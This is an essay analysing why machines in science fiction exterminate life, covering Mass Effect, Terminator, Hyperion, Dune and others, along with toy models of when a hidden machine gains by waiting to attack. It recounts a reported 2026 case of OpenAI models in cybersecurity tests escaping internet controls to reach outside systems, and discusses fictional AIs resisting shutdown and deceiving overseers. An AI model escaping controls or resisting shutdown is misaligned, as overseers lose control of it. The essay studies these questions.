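The Catalyst has machines slaughter some organic species to stop other machines from slaughtering all of them. The comparison would at least be worth making, absurd as the plan sounds, if machines would otherwise wipe out all organic life. The evidence for that claim is weak. The Reapers cut every cycle short, so nobody has ever seen machines wipe out all life. The cycles aren't separate trials either, because the Reapers leave behind a transport network and a huge space station that steer each new civilisation along the same technological path. In the third game, the player can also make peace between the quarians and the geth, intelligent machines that the quarians built and then tried to shut down, and the Catalyst has no good answer to that case.

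It offers Shepard three choices, each a different reply to the argument. Shepard can destroy the Reapers, which also kills all other thinking machines, including the peaceful ones. This ends the killing, but people could still build new machines that might rebel. Shepard can die and take control of the Reapers as an uploaded mind, on the premise that somebody has to police the galaxy. Or Shepard can merge organic and synthetic life everywhere, without asking anyone's permission, so that there are no longer two sides to fight. Chris Hepler, one of the writers, said in 2021 that the team deliberately made none of the choices perfectly right. An update after the game's release added a fourth option, to refuse all three, and if Shepard does so, the Reapers win.

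Many players hated the ending. The game came out on 6 March 2012, and within weeks a campaign called "Retake Mass Effect" demanded a new one. The campaign raised $80,000 for charity in less than two weeks. One player complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the game had not delivered what BioWare promised. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled that the advertising was not misleading because the endings differed enough. That June, BioWare released a free *Extended Cut*, which explained the Catalyst's logic more fully and showed what happened to the characters.

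Most complaints were about storytelling. Players had spent three games making choices that seemed to count for little at the end, and they found gaps in the plot. But some players also rejected the Catalyst's argument. In one popular fan theory, the whole scene is a hallucination caused by the Reapers, and Shepard can wake up only by choosing to destroy them. A fan-made modification called the *Happy Ending Mod* removes the Catalyst's appearance, leaves destroying the Reapers as the only ending and lets the friendly machines survive. The writers had also considered a different motive, that the Reapers wanted to stop other species from hastening the end of the universe by using dark energy. This suggests that the motive was still undecided long after the Reapers had become famous, which may be why the explanation felt like an afterthought.

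The Catalyst is almost a textbook case of a badly described goal. The words "at any cost" permitted everything it went on to do, and its makers hadn't said that they wanted to be alive when it finished. It departs from the textbook case when it makes its offer to Shepard. A machine that valued its goal would have every reason to keep an enemy away from the controls, but the Catalyst lifts the badly wounded Shepard up to them.

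### Benford's mechs and the pest problem

Benford's machines are not trying to protect humans from anything. In *In the Ocean of Night* (1977), the first of his Galactic Center novels, the British astronaut Nigel Walmsley learns from a robot probe passing through the solar system that machine civilisations are widespread and that living ones rarely last. In *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984), the crew of Walmsley's starship find machines they call Watchers, which orbit other worlds and suppress any life there that develops advanced technology.

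By the time of *Great Sky River*, the machines are making Snowglade colder and drier, because water and warmth are bad for them. The Family Bishop lives by raiding mech depots for food and parts, like rats in a granary. Most mechs ignore humans who stay out of the way, and specialised hunters deal with those who don't. The machines don't see this as a war, and they can wipe humans out without thinking about them much.

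The novel is built on the resource argument. The reader never has to learn what the mechs ultimately want, because almost any goal would require metal, energy and a dry climate. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a real AI could likewise kill people without loving or hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

A small real case of the same reasoning came in July 2026. Rojas recounts that OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and gained access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI tools company. OpenAI named persistence as one cause. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others, with more reasoning effort, tried increasingly risky methods. The models needed no hostility towards Hugging Face, because internet access was useful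 for finishing a test. The incident shows models using forbidden means to pursue a narrow goal, which is only the first step of the argument about extermination.

The argument explains the hunt less well. If the mechs only wanted Snowglade, they could go on drying it out and let the humans die of thirst. Tracking a few hundred people across a planet uses more resources than those people could ever steal. Pest control would stop once the humans were too few to matter, but the novel needs the hunt because it would have very little plot if the changing climate killed them.

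Benford deals with this partly by giving some of his machines other interests. The Mantis, which pursues the Bishops, is an artist that makes sculptures from the bodies and minds of the people it kills. That is horrible in a way that pest control isn't, and it means the Mantis pays attention to its victims. In the last novel, *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995), the mechs pursue three generations of Bishop men because they hold the key to human survival. By then the machines have reason to fear the humans they had treated as pests.

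### Hatred and the off switch

Fear is the best-known motive, mainly because of Skynet. In *Terminator 2* (1991), as Rojas recalls, Skynet is a military defence system that becomes self-aware soon after its makers turn it on. Frightened people try to shut it down, and it launches nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States. Other machines resent how people treated them. The Cylons of the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* had been slaves. Nemesis, in *Horizon Forbidden West*, grew out of rich colonists' failed attempt to make digital copies of their own minds. The colonists locked the copies away, and Nemesis hates them for it.

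Skynet's decision fits the instrumental argument quite well. A defence system can't defend anything once its owners switch it off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever it feels, if anything. The film adds self-awareness and fear, which the argument doesn't need. Rojas makes a similar point about misalignment in general, which "does not require an AI to become conscious, malicious, or rebellious".

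A machine without hatred would act differently after it had won. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer called AM hates humans so much that, after killing everyone else, it keeps five people alive for more than a century to torture them. A machine that only wanted their atoms would have killed them long ago. An indifferent machine might never chase a damaged ship into deep space, since the ship holds very little that it needs.

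These stories need a machine between the two, one that neither keeps its victims nor loses interest in them. Hatred is the simplest motive to give it, but the colder aim of preventing a rival would work as well. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which would be far more dangerous to the machine than any human fleet. A single surviving ship could therefore be worth hunting for centuries, provided that its passengers still had the knowledge to build one and could find the materials. Few of the works use this motive directly. The Watchers come close, attacking living species for what they might one day make.

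### Lem's machines without a motive

Lem's *The Invincible* does not fit in the table of motives. The warship *Invincible* lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*, and its crew discovers that the people aboard the *Condor* have lost all their memories. Clouds of tiny metal insects erased those memories. The insects descend from the self-copying machines of a lost alien ship, which fought one another until only two kinds remained, the insects and a sort of metal bush rooted in the ground.

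A single insect is harmless, but threatened insects gather into clouds that can climb as high as the weather reaches and give off an electromagnetic surge strong enough to wipe a human or electronic brain. No part of the swarm plans this. Cleverer machines on Regis III died out. Among the insects, those that swarmed when threatened outlasted those that didn't, and over a very long time this produced a weapon that nobody designed or wanted anything from.

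The swarm is therefore a hard case for anyone who explains killer machines by their goals. It behaves as though it were defending itself, but it has no goals. Instrumental convergence applies to machines that choose means to an end, while Lem reaches a similar result through selection alone. But selection gives the swarm no reason to leave its planet. It doesn't follow the *Invincible* into space, and people are safe from it if they stay away.

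The crew take a long time to accept this. They fight the clouds with heavier and heavier weapons, and the ship's most powerful vehicle attacks its own side after the swarm scrambles its electronic brain. Then Rohan, the first navigator, walks alone into the insects' territory to look for four missing men. He wears a device that masks his brain activity, stays calm, finds some of the men dead and comes back unhurt. He wants to ask people to leave the planet and its machines as they are. In an afterword to the novel, the critic Jerzy Jarzębski argues that the human advantage is the ability to stop fighting.

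## How the machine's long plan works

A long plan is a scheme that a machine pursues for far longer than a human life, and that its victims discover only late in the story. Most of the machines in these stories have one, but Lem's insects have no plan. Readers often find a plan's length the most frightening thing about it. MOSS works over decades, while the Reapers return every 50,000 years.

The full plot has five parts. The machine makes a first move that people miss or take for an accident. It waits, often until nobody remembers the danger. Meanwhile, people unknowingly do some of its work. Then an event triggers the attack. Late in the story, a character learns that the machine arranged disasters that everyone had blamed on bad luck.

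Writers freely leave out parts of this pattern. Vinge's Blight lies dormant in an old archive until researchers wake it, so the plot has a waiting period and a trigger. The 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* drops the secrecy by announcing in its opening titles that the Cylons have a plan. Reynolds, Simmons, and the co-authors Herbert and Anderson use most of the parts but differ on what the machine is waiting for.

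### The Inhibitors

In *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels, the plan begins about a billion years ago. Intelligent species fight over resources in the Dawn War, and nearly all of them die. One surviving species turns itself into machines called the Inhibitors. They predict that the Milky Way will collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about three billion years, and that the collision may leave both galaxies much less able to support life. They intend to limit the damage by moving stars. They decide that no living species could cooperate on a project of that size, so until the crisis has passed they wipe out every species that rises above a certain level of technology.

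The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that such a plan "may even be ultimately benevolent". The killing protects a project that protects whatever life comes later. But if living species can't cooperate on moving stars, that only gives the machines a reason to do the job alone. They have a reason to kill those species only if they also expect them to get in the way. Perhaps the machines learned to expect this from the Dawn War, since a people that can cross space will want the same stars and planets.

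According to Hachette India's *Redemption Ark* page, the Inhibitors seeded the universe with machines that detect intelligent life and then suppress it. After hundreds of millions of years the machines began to fail, and new civilisations, including humanity, slipped through. Intelligent life does arise in Reynolds's Galaxy, but the machines keep culling it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Reynolds, Alastair* entry reads the series as a response to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise.

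The archaeologist Dan Sylveste wants to know what killed the Amarantin, a people who vanished from the planet Resurgam long before humans came. His search leads him to a device that the Inhibitors left as a lure for curious species, and he wakes them by investigating it. An alien mind lodged in his head has steered him there without his knowledge. It belongs to a remnant of the Amarantin, who have been in hiding since their world died and want to know whether the Inhibitors are still active before emerging.

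These events end in 2567 on the series' calendar. *Inhibitor Phase* opens a little over two centuries later. By then the Inhibitors, after waiting for millions of years, have reduced human civilisation to scattered groups in hiding.

Hiding from them is extremely difficult. According to a review of the novel on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, they can detect almost anything in space warmer than the background glow left over from the Big Bang, which is less than three degrees above absolute zero, and every inhabited place is warmer than that. The people of Sun Hollow therefore live inside a planet, in a system full of dust, and disguise their radio traffic as the noise of their star.

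The opening of *Inhibitor Phase* shows how far this caution goes. Miguel de Ruyter has flown for weeks in a hibernation box to meet the incoming starship, carrying a single missile with an antimatter warhead. The missile is supposed to slip between the ship's two engine beams and explode just before impact, so that the blast looks like an engine failure to distant observers. Its steering jams. De Ruyter then sets his own shuttle to ram the ship and makes sure he can't call it off. Seconds before the collision, the ship blows up by itself. Half an hour later he picks up a distress signal, a radio pulse that repeats once a second. Sun Hollow has spent decades trying not to send this kind of regular, artificial signal. He turns the missile towards it. When a woman's voice asks for help, he whispers, "Are you a trap, designed to bait me into replying?"

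Glass used the refugee ship as a ruse to recruit de Ruyter, who doesn't know that he is Warren, the estranged brother of Nevil Clavain, and has forgotten a betrayal in his past life. In Approaching Pavonis (2021), a chapter that Reynolds posted on his blog, de Ruyter asks why she once brought up the Butcher of Tharsis, whom he remembers as Clavain, a soldier from five or six hundred years earlier. He later accuses her of making the remark to see how he would react. Glass hints at what she wants from him when she says that a man as ready to go to extremes as Clavain would be "quite useful to have around now". She takes him on a search for a weapon that takes decades of flight. The novel does include the late scene of the long plan, in which a man learns that his rescue mission was somebody else's idea, but the patient schemer is on the human side.

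The Inhibitors' weakness is that they can't revise their plan. In a speech Letson quotes, Pinky, a pig with human intelligence, calls them machines "too dumb to realise their programming no longer makes any sense". They resemble Saberhagen's berserkers, whose orders outlived their purpose, but the Inhibitors' purpose still has three billion years to run. Whether their plan makes sense depends on how likely the collision is to ruin both galaxies and how much good moving the stars would do, and the humans in the books can't check either.

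Reynolds worked without a plan. In John Knych's interview *Alastair Reynolds*, he calls the series a "big, messy thing", "inconsistent" and "sprawling", and says he never meant it to build to one conclusion. He says he had not thought about the role of accident in his fiction until he was asked, but that he enjoys using it to drive a story because the universe does things to people whether they are good or bad. This explains the odd contrast in the books between the Inhibitors, who plan for billions of years, and individual people, to whom almost everything happens by chance.

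### The TechnoCore's staged war

Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989), which Reynolds read around 1990, was one of the novels that convinced him large-scale space adventure could still be exciting. The plan of the machines in *Hyperion* depends on people being unable to do without them, and the machines have no interest in the end of the galaxy.

By the 29th century humans live on well over a hundred planets. Publishers Weekly's *Fall of Hyperion* review describes the Web that connects these worlds as "an instantaneous travel system created and operated by artificial intelligences". A person can step through one of its gateways, called farcasters, and come out on another planet. The AIs of the TechnoCore also advise the human government, the Hegemony. Nobody knows where their hardware is. The only people who have refused the Core's help are the Ousters, who left for deep space long ago and altered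 their bodies to live there. Most citizens of the Web fear the Ousters and trust the Core.

The Core is split into three factions, according to EBSCO's plot summary. The Volatiles want to get rid of humans altogether, the Ultimates are prepared to make way for a negotiated new order, and the Stables would rather go on living alongside people. All three have hidden their differences from the humans they advise.

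The story's hidden beginning is the loss of Earth, which a black hole destroyed centuries before the main events. People believe that scientists released the black hole by mistake. The survivors scattered among the stars, and the farcasters later linked their new homes. In the second novel, *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the private detective Brawne Lamia enters the Core's information network, where a huge AI named Ummon tells her that the Core was responsible for the black hole. SuperSummary adds that the Stables secretly moved the planet.

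The attack comes in disguise, and its steps fit together like this:

1. The Ousters move against the planet Hyperion, and the Hegemony sends its fleets to defend it.
2. With the fleets away, an enemy that looks like the Ousters invades the Web itself. It bombards the planet Heaven's Gate and burns the forest world God's Grove.
3. The Core offers the frightened government a superweapon, a version of its "deathwand", for use against the Ousters at Hyperion. It would kill every human being within range, on the planet as well as in the enemy ships.

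The humans would ask for the bomb and set it off themselves. Everyone who takes part, from the admirals to Meina Gladstone, the head of government, is working for the Core without knowing it. The billions of people who walk through farcasters every day are also unknowingly working for it in a small way.

Two pieces of evidence expose the plan. An admiral whose force is being destroyed reports that the bodies of captured "Ousters" destroy themselves, as do the bodies of cybrids, which are human bodies with AI minds. A diplomat known only as the Consul reaches the real Ousters, who tell him that they have attacked only Hyperion. Only the Core could have launched the other attacks. Gladstone then learns, through the dreams of a cybrid copy of the poet John Keats, that the Core lives inside the farcaster system. She orders her forces to destroy the whole system at once, and a general carries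 the Core's weapon into a farcaster so that it disappears with the network. Worlds that depended on the Web fall into chaos, and a mob kills Gladstone, who does nothing to stop it.

The Core relies on the belief that nobody goes to war with something they need, which for centuries protected it better than any weapon could. In an exchange recorded on TV Tropes, the Core's representative tells Gladstone that declaring war on the AIs would be like attacking one's car after hearing about an accident. She replies that her grandfather once shot a car that wouldn't start. Gladstone rejects the argument, and her civilisation falls as a result.

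The factions help Simmons explain how the heroes learn of the plan, which every writer of this plot has to do. A society with three parties has dissenters, so Ummon can reveal a secret that a single mind would have no reason to share. The factions also explain why the Core took so long, since some of its members did not want the war. The weak point is that Ummon explains the whole scheme to a human prisoner and then lets her go, which gains the Volatiles and the Ultimates nothing.

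The Core survives, and in *Endymion* (1996), set 274 years later, the Catholic Church rules most of the human worlds with the Core as its secret partner. A parasite shaped like a cross now lets humans return from the dead. The Core has also supplied a starship engine so violent that it kills everyone aboard, and only crews that can be resurrected can use it. As in the old arrangement, the machines have given people something they can't bear to give up.

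### Omnius and the two versions of the Jihad

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set in an empire without computers. More than ten thousand years earlier, in the Butlerian Jihad, people destroyed all their thinking machines and adopted a commandment against building machines in the likeness of a human mind. In his study *Frank Herbert*, Tim O'Reilly calls this revolt the fundamental fact of the empire's history, because it forced people to train themselves to do what computers had done.

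Yet Herbert describes the Jihad very briefly, and his original novels contain no robot army with a plan. A priestess tells the young hero that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this allowed "other men with machines" to enslave them. In a later book, the emperor Leto II says that the Jihad was aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* concludes that humanity was less afraid of AI than of the people who designed and controlled it, and adds that the Jihad was mainly a clever way for Herbert to set computers aside and write about power.

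Frank Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson kept the elder Herbert's idea in three prequels (2002–2004) and added a later stage. According to the Goodreads page for *The Butlerian Jihad*, ambitious people first use powerful computers to conquer the heart of the old human empire, then move their own brains into machine bodies. This much agrees with the priestess's account. But the tyrants let a network of computers, each known as Omnius, run their planets, and Omnius takes over from them. The machines rule for a thousand years before the surviving free humans rebel.

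By the third prequel, *The Battle of Corrin* (2004), Omnius is down to its last stronghold, and too many people have forgotten that "their machine enemies never sleep", according to the publisher's text on the bookseller Bookends' site. Humans win the final battle, but Omnius first sends a transmission into deep space. In ST-Minutiae's *Answers... and Yet More Questions* (2005), a reader found it ironic that a computer would launch itself into the void without knowing where it would end up, and called the gamble very human. The reader also guessed that Omnius would return, and wondered if it might be the unnamed menace in Frank Herbert's last *Dune* novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985).

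In Frank Herbert's last *Dune* novels, a violent order of women called the Honored Matres returns from unexplored space, fleeing an enemy he hadn't identified when he died in 1986. His son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson said they found notes for a seventh book in a safe-deposit box. In their two sequels (2006–2007), the Honored Matres have led the enemy home. Kirkus Reviews identifies it as Omnius, now a "megalomaniacal intelligent machine" accompanied by the robot Erasmus, who studies human beings. It isn't clear how much of Omnius came from Herbert's notes.

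Omnius has prepared by having shape-changing servants called Face Dancers replace people in key positions. The human fleet that gathers to meet the machines relies on navigation devices from the planet Ix and planet-burning weapons called Obliterators, but sabotage disables both when the battle begins. As in Simmons, though on a smaller scale, people have trusted their lives to equipment from the enemy's agents. Defeat looks certain until a being called the Oracle of Time arrives with a thousand ships, breaks up the machine fleet and carries Omnius off into another dimension. Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought the authors had set themselves a steep challenge in *Sandworms of Dune* and failed to meet it.

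On Hachette UK's page for *Sandworms of Dune*, the machines return after "tens of thousands of years", but in the novel Omnius gives the figure as fifteen thousand. The story offers little reason for so long a delay. Omnius had to rebuild from a single signal, but even at one doubling a century, one self-copying machine would become 275 billion after 38 doublings, or 3,800 years. The delay comes from Frank Herbert's existing chronology, which puts about fifteen thousand years between the Jihad and *Chapterhouse: Dune*, so machines from the Jihad had to wait that long to reappear in the later period.

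The later version has become the more visible one. The television series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024) opens with a battle against war robots. Space.com's *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?* compares the battle to *The Terminator* and describes it as a spectacle that Frank Herbert's books never contained. Viewers who know *Dune* from the screen may well take the Jihad for a war against evil robots, though in the original it was a revolt against a way of living and whoever profited from it.

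### When does waiting pay?

A machine that waits grows stronger, but it also gives people more time to discover it. A small model, made for this report and not taken from any of the novels, illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose that an attack today would fail with chance q. As the machine gathers strength, that chance shrinks at a steady rate g per year, so an attack in year t wins with chance 1 − q·e^(−gt). The plan can also leak. If h is the yearly risk of discovery, it stays secret until year t with chance e^(−ht). Assume that a machine whose plan comes out early loses. It then has to keep its secret and also win the fight, so its overall chance is the product

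P(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − q·e^(−gt)).

At first the growing strength matters more, and later the risk of discovery does. The best moment to attack is the point where the two balance:

t = (1/g) · ln( q(g + h)/h ).

Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks today, and its 40% chance of losing (q = 0.4) falls by about a tenth each year (g = 0.1). The table gives its best choice for different risks of discovery.

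| Yearly risk of discovery (h) | Best year to attack | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 61% |
| 1% | 15 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 37 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 99% |

If the risk is above about 7% a year, the formula gives a negative wait, so the machine should attack immediately. Below that, each tenfold reduction in the risk of discovery adds only 23 years to the best wait. With these values of q and g, a wait of fifteen thousand years would be best only after some 650 such reductions, and no secret is that safe. Even at a risk of 0.1% a year, Omnius's chance of staying hidden for the whole period would have been about three in ten million.

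The model is crude, and its conclusions depend on its assumptions. If discovery isn't fatal and only forces the machine to attack at once with whatever strength it has, waiting always helps a little. With a 1% yearly risk of discovery, the machine's chance of winning climbs towards 96.4%, but it reaches 96.2% after fifty years, so waiting longer gains almost nothing. Humans might also be getting stronger, and if they do so faster than the machine, delay reduces its chances. A slower machine would wait longer. But for fifteen thousand years to be the best choice, with the risk of discovery slowed in proportion, its chance of losing would have to shrink by only about 1% a century, which would be oddly slow for a superintelligence.

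Strategy can explain a wait of decades, but not one of millennia. The best explanation in these books for the longer wait is the sleeper, a machine that does nothing until it receives a signal. The Inhibitors' sentinels wait because there is nobody to kill yet, not to gather strength, and the length of the wait depends on how long their victims take to evolve. A sentinel that wakes when a species first travels to other stars also meets that species near its weakest. The drawback is that the machines wear out. In Reynolds's books, humans get as far as they do only because the old machines have begun to break down.

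The TechnoCore has a different reason to wait. As long as people are useful to it, or to some of its members, it gains more by keeping them alive than by killing them, and it attacks when the faction that wants them dead prevails. In the model, a machine wants only victory, so the model can't describe a partnership that breaks down. Omnius has neither reason to wait, because it isn't asleep and, once it has rebuilt its forces, it has no use for the humans it left behind.

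### What patience does for the storyteller

Writers still give their machines more patience than strategy requires, partly because a long war makes the story bigger. A war that started a billion years ago fills the Galaxy with wreckage, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Reynolds describes his setting as a "palimpsest", a page scraped clean and reused, with older writing showing through. His characters can uncover the enemy's history by digging, so he doesn't need a machine like Ummon to explain it.

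A patient enemy can also frighten people without appearing. Orbit, the American publisher of *Inhibitor Phase*, calls the thing outside Sun Hollow "ruthless, infinitely patient". The patience matters more, because De Ruyter's people can't hope to outlast an enemy that doesn't tire. They don't know how long they will have to keep quiet, and their fear shows in a school mural, where a child paints wolves bursting out of the clouds. The fear shapes their politics too. De Ruyter volunteers for the mission partly to make amends for mishandling a coup and the execution that followed it.

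The machine's patience also explains how a whole civilisation could fail to notice its plan. People overlook the TechnoCore's scheming because the TechnoCore has always been there and always been helpful, and they overlook Omnius because the last person who fought it died thousands of years before. Both explanations are fairly believable. People don't inspect something that has worked perfectly for as long as anyone can remember, and after a few centuries a warning turns into a legend or a religious commandment.

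Another advantage of a long plan, which authors seldom mention, is that a writer can add it afterwards. Reynolds had no overall plan, Simmons overturned much of his own ending six years later, and Herbert and Anderson turned an enemy that another writer had left nameless into the return of their own villain. In a 2023 prequel, MOSS claims to have caused disasters that audiences first saw in 2019. In each case, revealing a hidden plan lets the writer tie loose ends together and makes the machine appear to have foresight that the writer lacked.

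A plan like this reduces suspense. If the machine arranged everything, the characters' choices begin to look like part of the plan, and the author has to find something the machine failed to foresee. Simmons does this best, because the Core fails to foresee Gladstone's decision as a result of its own belief that people will never give up what they depend on. The Oracle of Time has no such connection to Omnius's plan, and she defeats it after fifteen thousand years of preparation simply because she is more powerful.

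## How a war is fought between the stars

In the 1980s the astronomer Michael Hart argued that interstellar wars would be extremely rare because the distances are too great and the journeys too long. He thought a typical civilisation might fight a major one only once in 50,000 years. This reasoning applies much less to a machine that can spend thousands of years travelling than to people, who would have to pay for a fleet and then die long before it arrived. Distance still determines how fast the machine can spread, whom it can catch and how much warning its victims get.

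### How fast the machines spread

If the Galaxy has a hundred billion stars, which is a low estimate, 37 rounds of doubling are enough to put a machine at every one. How long a round takes depends on the engineering, and *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first paper to work that out in detail. Its probe weighs about ten million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and flies at 12% of light speed. On arrival it lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a moon of a planet like Jupiter. The seed's own machines would need 390,000 years to build the next probe directly, so they spend 500 years building a large factory, which then builds a probe in another 500.

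If each round takes a thousand years, 37 rounds take 37,000 years. Crossing the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes a million years, so travel takes up most of the time.

That holds only if the machines choose their routes well. If each probe takes a century to fly to a star ten light-years away and then stops for a thousand years to build the next one, crossing the Galaxy takes 10,000 hops and about 11 million years, close to Freitas's own estimate of ten million. If some probes fly a thousand light-years between stops, the longest route has 100 stops and takes 1.1 million years, while the copies they leave behind fill in the stars they passed. Long hops also reduce the number of generations, and a line of copies is more likely to survive 100 generations than 10,000. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, examines recent claims that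 such machines must fail after a certain number of generations and so never get far.

For anyone fighting the machines, the factory matters more than the wider Galaxy. People who find the factory's seed early face a few hundred tonnes of equipment on one moon. Freitas calculates that if nobody finds it and it grows for a thousand years instead of 500, the factory could build three starships every two years.

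### A chase that lasts sixty years

Suppose a refugee ship leaves at 0.10c (a tenth of light speed) and a hunter sets out after it 20 years later at 0.15c. When the ship has been travelling for t years, it has covered 0.10t light-years and the hunter has covered 0.15(t − 20). The distances are equal when t = 60, so the hunter catches the ship 60 years after it left, six light-years out.

The crew would know long before then, because light from the hunter's launch would reach them about 22 years into the voyage. In the remaining 38 years, children born on the ship could grow up and have children of their own. Reynolds builds much of *Redemption Ark* (2002) around a slower-than-light chase, although both crews in it are human.

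At these speeds, each year of lead lets the refugees travel another 0.3 light-years before the hunter catches them. With a 20-year lead, they could reach Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, about six years before it does. They would need a lead of 133 years to beat it to a star 40 light-years away.

The hunter also has to decide whether to stop at its target. Braking requires the same change in speed as accelerating, and the hunter has to carry the fuel for it from the start. In Freitas's design, the stages that slow the probe down weigh about 107,000 tonnes, and getting them up to speed takes a ship a hundred times heavier. A hunter that only has to hit its target needs neither the braking stages nor such a large ship to accelerate them.

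### Missiles that arrive just behind their own light

A relativistic weapon needs no explosive. Each kilogram carries a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.9c, γ is 2.29 and each kilogram carries the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT. The launcher has to supply that energy, which is roughly a thousandth of the electricity the world generates in a year.

The victims can't see the launch until its light arrives, and by then the missile is close behind. From a distance of D light-years, the warning in years is D(1/v − 1), with v as a fraction of light speed. For a launch ten light-years away:

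| Speed | Flight time | Warning | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 100 years | 90 years | 0.1 megatons |
| 0.5c | 20 years | 10 years | 3.3 megatons |
| 0.9c | 11.1 years | 1.1 years | 28 megatons |
| 0.99c | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131 megatons |

These are the longest warnings possible, since they assume that someone is watching the right part of the sky and recognises the launch.

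Light lag hampers the attacker too. If the target is ten light-years away, the attacker sees it as it was ten years ago, and a missile at 0.9c takes another 11 years to arrive, so the attacker has to aim 21 years ahead. This is easy with a planet, whose orbit hardly changes, but hopeless with a ship that may turn at any time. A very fast missile also cannot correct its course by much. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel with a Lorentz factor of about 10,000. If its engines could accelerate it at no more than 1 g, it could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, about four times the width of the Earth.

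*The Killing Star* follows these rules closely. The missiles that wreck Earth are boulder-sized lumps of metal, and a fleet then comes for the people the missiles couldn't target. Colonists inside the dwarf planet Ceres switch off their radios and cut their power almost to nothing, but the heat and dust of ordinary life have already given away their location. The attackers broadcast a computer virus along with the 1985 charity song "We Are the World". One of the colony's robots picks up the virus and builds self-copying molecules that take the habitat apart.

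### The case for striking first

Two survivors end up as captives on an alien ship, where a squid-like creature explains that humans were attacked because they had learned to build ships that travel close to light speed, which made them too dangerous to have as neighbours. The reasoning rests on three assumptions: any species will put its own survival before everyone else's, no species gets to the top by being timid, and each will expect the same of the others. A thousand-tonne passenger ship at 0.9c has about 28 million megatons of kinetic energy, thousands of times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Nobody can tell from a distance whether it will slow down, and a species that waited for proof would have only a year's warning.

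The time light takes to travel slightly strengthens the case for striking first. A civilisation a thousand light-years away appears as it was a thousand years ago, so it may look harmless when it already has starships. *Redshifted civilizations* argues that this gives fast travellers a strong motive either to hide or to destroy possible rivals in advance.

The usual reply comes from the Cold War. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), by Janne Korhonen, points out that two hostile powers each had a reason to launch a disarming first strike, yet deterrence held. It concludes that even irrationally aggressive civilisations can probably be deterred. Deterrence requires some of the victim's weapons to survive, which the targeting problem makes likely for any people with ships away from home. In the novel, for example, one group of survivors hides close to the Sun and several years later makes it explode,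 destroying the invaders.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, raises a different objection, that the argument usually has only two players. Ten of the sixteen treatments he examined assume that everyone who matters is already known. In one of his examples, a neighbour is certain to attack in every round after the first. If nobody else is around, striking it gives you an average of 2.63 rounds of life out of three, against 1.91 if you do nothing. This can change if there is also a third party you haven't detected, which might attack you, help you or strike the neighbour itself. Striking is still better, whatever else you believe, as long as the chance that the third party acts is no more than 44.5%. Above that, the better choice depends on what you think the third party would do. If the game runs for two hundred rounds after the first, the limit drops to 3.9%.

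So the case for striking first depends on an assumption about who else is out there that nobody can check. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, makes the kind of argument Dam has in mind. Ellery treats first contact as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, and concludes that the logic leads to a berserker strategy. A hidden witness might change that conclusion. Dam's result doesn't favour peace either, since cooperating with the neighbour also depends on guesses about the witness.

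These objections apply less to the machines in this fiction than to living aliens. A threat of revenge works on someone with a home to lose, but a machine with copies in thousands of systems loses little when one is destroyed. A berserker would accept its own destruction if enough life died with it. In the last pages of *The Killing Star*, the squid-like alien turns out to serve a powerful artificial intelligence, so the novel is closer to a machine war than its living soldiers suggest.

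### Machines that fight other machines

In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), the machines that destroy Earth come to the planet themselves. Jupiter's moon Europa vanishes, and strange objects turn up in Death Valley and the Australian desert. In California a dying alien warns that world-destroying machines are on the way, while robots in Australia offer friendship and knowledge. The alien and the robots are both fakes, meant to confuse governments while the machines drop two extremely dense masses into the Earth, one of matter and one of antimatter. When the two meet, the planet breaks apart. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists these "deceptive machines" among the descendants of the berserkers.

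The deception makes sense because these machines build copies of themselves from the worlds they destroy. A missile launched from ten light-years away can kill a planet's people, but the machines still have to go there to collect the rubble. Because they work within reach of their victims, they need some way to keep the victims from interfering.

A second kind of machine, built to oppose the first, rescues a few thousand people. In *Anvil of Stars* (1992), some of their children set out in a ship run by these machines, under a law that condemns any civilisation that makes killer probes. It is hard to work out whom to punish. If the probes travelled 100 light-years at a tenth of light speed, they left home a thousand years before they reached Earth, and an avenging ship at the same speed would need another thousand to get there. By then the probes' builders may be dead or changed beyond recognition,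 and a species that disguises its weapons can also disguise its home. The inhabitants of the system the children reach seem friendly and deny responsibility. The children argue bitterly about the evidence before destroying the system.

In David Brin's "Lungfish" (1986), different species have sent out self-copying probes for different purposes, and the probes compete. *Self-replicating spacecraft* compares this competition to natural selection, with rival designs struggling over the same raw material. Cray (2015), in *A River of Time*, describes "Lungfish" as the story of a probe hidden in the asteroid belt, watching as humans gradually discover the danger around them. Brin later worked the story into his novel *Existence* (2012). According to *A Complicated Existence* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, probes in the novel wake after lying dormant since about the time of the dinosaurs and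 destroy one another over quarrels whose founders seem to be extinct.

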